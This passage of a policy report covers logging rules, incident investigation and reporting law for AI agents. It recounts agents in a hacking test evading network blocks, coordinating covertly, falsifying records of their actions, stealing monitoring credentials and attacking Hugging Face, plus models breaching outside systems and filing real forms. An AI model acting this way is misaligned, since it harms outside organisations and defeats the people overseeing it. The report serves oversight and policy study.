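Each request to another company has to include the trace's identifier. A standard for web traffic already provides a place for it, but the other company may ignore it. A log that uses the format may still contain too little information. Under OpenTelemetry's guidelines, software should leave out instructions and replies unless the deployer turns them on, because they may be sensitive. A deployer that keeps this default will know, for example, that an agent called the delete tool at 06:12, but not what the agent had read beforehand.

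### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risky situations and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Developers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise.

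The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Many general-purpose agents will fall outside both groups.

The Act also leaves most of what a log must contain unspecified. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. For other systems, a log could meet the six-month requirement and still lack the text an agent read before it acted.

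Six months of full logs for the example fleet would take up about 158 terabytes and cost about $4,000 a month to store at the assumed price. A deployer can therefore afford to keep more than the law requires, but it needs a reason to keep personal data that long, because EU data protection law forbids keeping it for longer than necessary.

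## Investigating incidents, and what those of 2026 showed

Logs record what an agent did, but someone still has to work out why it did it and what to change. Aviation has an international procedure for such investigations, but AI does not. In 2026, AI companies mostly investigated their own incidents.

### How aviation investigates accidents

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets out how countries investigate aircraft accidents. The country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft can send representatives. Investigators must be independent and have unrestricted access to the evidence. They should circulate preliminary findings within 30 days and publish a final report within a year if possible. A country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to reply.

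Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Police and courts can still look for someone to blame, but they must do so separately. In the United States, nobody can use an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. People who fear punishment have reason to hide their mistakes, which are often what investigators most need to hear about.

Investigators' independence from the regulator matters because the regulator may be part of the cause. The NTSB doesn't run air traffic control or make its rules, so after the Washington collision it could freely report that the FAA had failed to review the helicopter route.

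Accidents are rare, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names and passes on warnings about hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for an accident or a crime. These reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is, since a rise in reports may only mean that more people are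 willing to write them.

### How to analyse an agent incident

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and most incidents combine several of these. When the sales-report agent deleted another team's folder, the system factor might have been a delete tool that gives no warning, and the contextual factors a full disk and a folder with an old-sounding name. The cognitive error was to infer from the name that nobody needed the folder. A better model might avoid this error, but a tool that warns before deleting recently opened folders would protect against it whichever model the agent used.

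Investigators can test a suspected cause by recreating the incident with and without it. ITmedia's *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト* describes how researchers at Texas A&M University did this for 108 test cases based on reported incidents. For each case, software built two simulated environments that were identical except that only one contained the suspected cause. An AI model from a different company checked each environment. An ordinary program then inspected the final files and data for harm, so the result didn't depend on what the agent claimed.

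The researchers reproduced the original harm in 96 of the 108 cases, sometimes only after adjusting the environment or trying older models. In 62 cases there was no attacker, and the agent overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a test that shared a database with the live system. The researchers sorted 72 harmful cases by cause. In 23 of them the agent acted on the wrong target, and in 21 it took drastic actions that were not subject to a check or limit. Repeating a rule such as "don't change anything" in the instructions did not prevent most of the harm. Reproducing a harm shows that a factor can cause it, but not that the factor caused it in the original incident.

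Investigators have to find where a run went wrong before they can test a cause, and this may take days in a long log. Microsoft Research's AgentRx (2026) automates part of the search. It derives rules that the run should have followed, such as "look up the customer before issuing a refund", and checks every step against them. A language model then uses the list of violations to identify the step that made the run fail and the type of cause. On 115 hand-labelled failed runs, Microsoft reported that AgentRx was 23.6% better at finding the step and 22.9% better at naming the cause than simply asking a model.

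People have to check a random sample of what such tools find against the original log. But this check doesn't reveal what the tools missed. To estimate that, investigators can pick events at random from the log and see whether the tools found them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure what the models could do. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often customers' agents attack anyone, but it is a good test of fleet oversight because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and was responsible for containing them.

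METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws and passwords that people had left exposed online, coordinated through a message board they had improvised, and falsified some records of their own actions.

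The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents in a shared software store |
| About 26 May | Agents get around the block on internet access, and an OpenAI team notices both this and the messages |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
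| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the store; an alert follows, and responders find that agents had gained administrator access |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a repaired store |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
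| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

The alert of 19 July came just over eight days after the first break-in, and Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then. But OpenAI had its first warning 54 days before that alert, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

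Even on 19 July, responders were slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but they did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. The secrets included credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### Why the agents did it

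An unreleased research model was behind most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. During its training, some agents received rewards for solving tasks by forbidden means. One agent couldn't set the time on a social media post as its task required, so it took control of the machine and changed the time that way. In a later review, OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common as one of the training runs went on.

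Many ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible, which made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

The agents also misunderstood how they were being scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task, but they didn't submit it because they believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check, which, according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't implemented.

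Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for several hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Agents often recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help other agents. A supervisor can't assume that an agent will respect a limit because it recognises it.

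### Which parts of oversight failed

OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the software store. This made the agents harder to tell apart, and a single credential let all of them write messages there.

Separation also failed at the store. Each agent had its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes fetched software through the store, so agents could see anything another agent left there. The store could also reach the internet when the agents couldn't, so they could get out through it. A deployer should check every service that its sandboxes share, because a weakness in any one of them can break the isolation.

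Monitoring didn't cover enough of the fleet. OpenAI mainly used chain-of-thought monitoring on agents that wrote code for its staff, and used it much less on agents in training and tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

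The most serious failure was in escalation. Security tools raised one alert two weeks before the break-in and another six days before it, and people investigated both. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. Yet in early July, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response still didn't understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI repaired the flaw the agents had used and resumed testing two days after the alert of 5 July. The repair didn't address the agents' tendency to look for another flaw, and they were online again within about a day.

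OpenAI's alert of 27 June resembled the United crew's near miss, because in both cases the people who understood the warning weren't the ones who needed it. Even with better monitors, OpenAI would have needed a rule that agents which get around a limit must stop until someone has explained their behaviour.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the software store from its research sandboxes and greatly restricted their access to other systems. High-risk agents must now run behind two separate network barriers and in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that are harder to break out of. OpenAI also shut down the research model and locked away its files. It is using its own models to search for weaknesses in these defences.

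OpenAI now also monitors training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the agents. Under this rule, staff would have stopped the tests on 19 July by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI is also building software that stops a test if nobody responds.

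Faster alerts wouldn't have changed the decision of 27 June, when staff investigated and chose to let the run continue. To address this, OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents, and specifying who can stop or restart the agents. These rules were still planned at the time of its August report, and their success will depend on whether staff follow them when a test is running late.

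OpenAI also tested whether its ordinary safeguards would have helped. With the instructions and software it uses for customers, models compromised systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often. The experiments were preliminary and run by OpenAI itself, and they don't show what the agents would have done after finding a message board used by many other agents.

### What the outside investigators could and couldn't examine

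Before the inquiry, METR had proposed how outside investigators should explain why an agent misbehaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to establish which models took part, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Investigators should then trace the behaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. This could take months, but a narrower initial investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

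Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits.

| What METR had asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The chance to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 agent logs, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
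| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the scope |

OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The inquiry did not cover the May warnings, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards, or its response. So no outsider examined why staff let the run continue on 27 June, which is perhaps the most useful question for anyone supervising a fleet. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted every important removal.

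The investigators couldn't read the logs themselves because most were very long, often millions of words or word fragments. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that a code change at Hugging Face was malicious and had a deceptive description.

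GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They found no sign of this, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They did check some results, for example by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. They could have reduced the risk further by having another company's model repeat part of the analysis, though OpenAI would have had to agree to share the logs.

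Even this limited inquiry produced findings that differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scoring. OpenAI also says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify tool calls affected the logs its monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the logs they received, all of them small tests. The two reports may describe different logs or different attempts, but readers can't tell which, and people outside OpenAI know about the discrepancy only because there was a second report.

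### How long other incidents went unnoticed

The table compares the incidents of 2026 for which at least some dates are public.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent at Meta exposes user and company data | March | The same day or the next | 2 hours |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By Hugging Face no later than 13 July; by OpenAI on 19 July | About 2 days for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI |
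| An OpenAI agent enters a restricted part of Australia's Medicare portal | Unknown | August | Unknown, but under 84 days if this is the breach that OpenAI reported to Australia after 84 days |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations' systems | April at the earliest | By 30 July | Unknown, at most about four months |
| Anthropic's models submit 20 visa applications | May | By October | Unknown, at most about five months |

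In the Medicare case, an agent was researching public spending on health. *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' medical records.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models also happened during hacking tests. TechFeed, a Japanese news service, reports that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic found three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. One model continued even after recognising that it had probably reached a real company's systems. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the break-ins dated back to April.

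In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that another Anthropic model used a police website to send a false tip about a murder, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description.

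Sometimes the victim notices at once but can't tell who is responsible. In May, attackers flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, forcing it to stop accepting new users. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), outside researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating.

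Companies take much longer to tell the public. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, compiled by the security company Manifold Security. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. That includes the time companies spent investigating and making repairs, so it doesn't measure how quickly they noticed. Only 24% of disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

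### Why known incidents are a biased sample

An incident gets onto such a list only if someone notices it, connects it to an agent and makes it public. Each step favours certain kinds of incident. For example, people are more likely to notice a crashed server than a wrong figure in a report. A company that monitors its agents well will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and may look less safe as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI appear so often partly because they looked for incidents and published what they found.

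The reported delays are also biased downward. Suppose half of all incidents come to light within a day and half only after a year. A list covering the past six months would contain only the first kind, so the typical delay would appear to be a day or less. Manifold's median of 70 days is probably too low as well, because agents may have caused incidents last summer that nobody has disclosed yet.

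Searching for incidents can reduce the bias. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's disclosure, AI developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. In a May 2026 report, METR documented 44 incidents at four large developers, based partly on information the companies hadn't published. Outsiders can search too. The research lab Transluce publishes traces of agents it finds on the public internet, and its *Incident Investigations* lists some cases for which nobody knows the model or the operator. None of these sources shows how common incidents are, because none reports how many agents ran without one.

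### Who has to report an incident

Laws in force in late 2026 require companies to report only some agent incidents, mostly those that involve the largest models.

| Place | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of the most advanced models report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
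| New York | Large developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| United States, federal | The White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately | No specific law |
| Australia | Companies would have to report security incidents that their AI causes | The government is preparing a law |

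The attack on Hugging Face shows the gaps in these rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to California officials, the attack didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Most categories in California's law involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share lessons with one another.

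Reporting deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident do nothing about slow detection. A developer that takes four months to notice a break-in and reports it the next day has met the deadline. Stricter deadlines could discourage companies from looking, unless the law also requires them to monitor their agents.

The White House gave its instruction in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then assigned a defence official to design a process for reporting incidents to the government. Federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, wrote that companies still decided how, when and what to report. Washington State's attorney general has proposed a rule that would require companies to tell residents if an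 AI agent accessed their personal data without authorisation, according to Riley (2026), in *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*.

These laws mainly cover developers, but many deployers run agents on freely downloadable models. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that such a model could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No large developer would be monitoring such a worm, so reports would have to come from its victims or from independent researchers.

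### Whether independent investigation should be compulsory

GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, including those during training and testing. It also wants developers to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace, and share lessons with the rest of the industry. Toh (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that Congress should examine the failures behind recent incidents as a basis for regulation.

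The investigation that OpenAI voluntarily invited is the best argument for a legal duty. OpenAI cooperated more than it had to, twice inviting the investigators back and giving them more data when they said theirs was incomplete. But it still decided which dates they could examine and whether they could judge its response. Wijk and colleagues also admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected how they drafted and edited the report. Investigators with legal powers, like those who examine airline accidents, don't depend on the company's goodwill.

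Critics can reply that compulsion would make companies less open. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents that no law obliged them to reveal, and they might have searched less thoroughly if each discovery had led to a government investigation. The risk grows if disclosure can also lead to prosecution. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two US senators announced in October, would make companies civilly and criminally liable when agents they build or run hack someone. GovAI therefore proposes trying out a "safe harbour" that would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. NASA's reporting system shows that this can work for honest mistakes, but it protects individual pilots, who have less to gain than a company from calling a deliberate risk a mistake.

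Confidentiality is a weaker objection, because investigators can see everything and publish only part of it, as air accident investigators already do with cockpit recordings. They could leave out trade secrets and details that would teach attackers how to repeat a break-in. The investigators or a court, not the company, should decide what to leave out.

There may also be too few qualified investigators. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site with unreliable tools and covered only part of one incident, and METR estimates that a full inquiry could take months. The cost of computing shouldn't be the obstacle, since even $400,000 worth for every incident on Manifold's list would have come to about $24 million. People who understand how training shapes a model's behaviour are harder to find, and many of them work for the companies under investigation.

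Governments can deal with the shortage by reserving full investigations for incidents in which agents enter another organisation's systems, cause serious harm, or keep operating after someone orders them to stop. Confidential reports would be enough for most near misses. This rule would have required full investigations of the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins, but only a short report on the visa applications.
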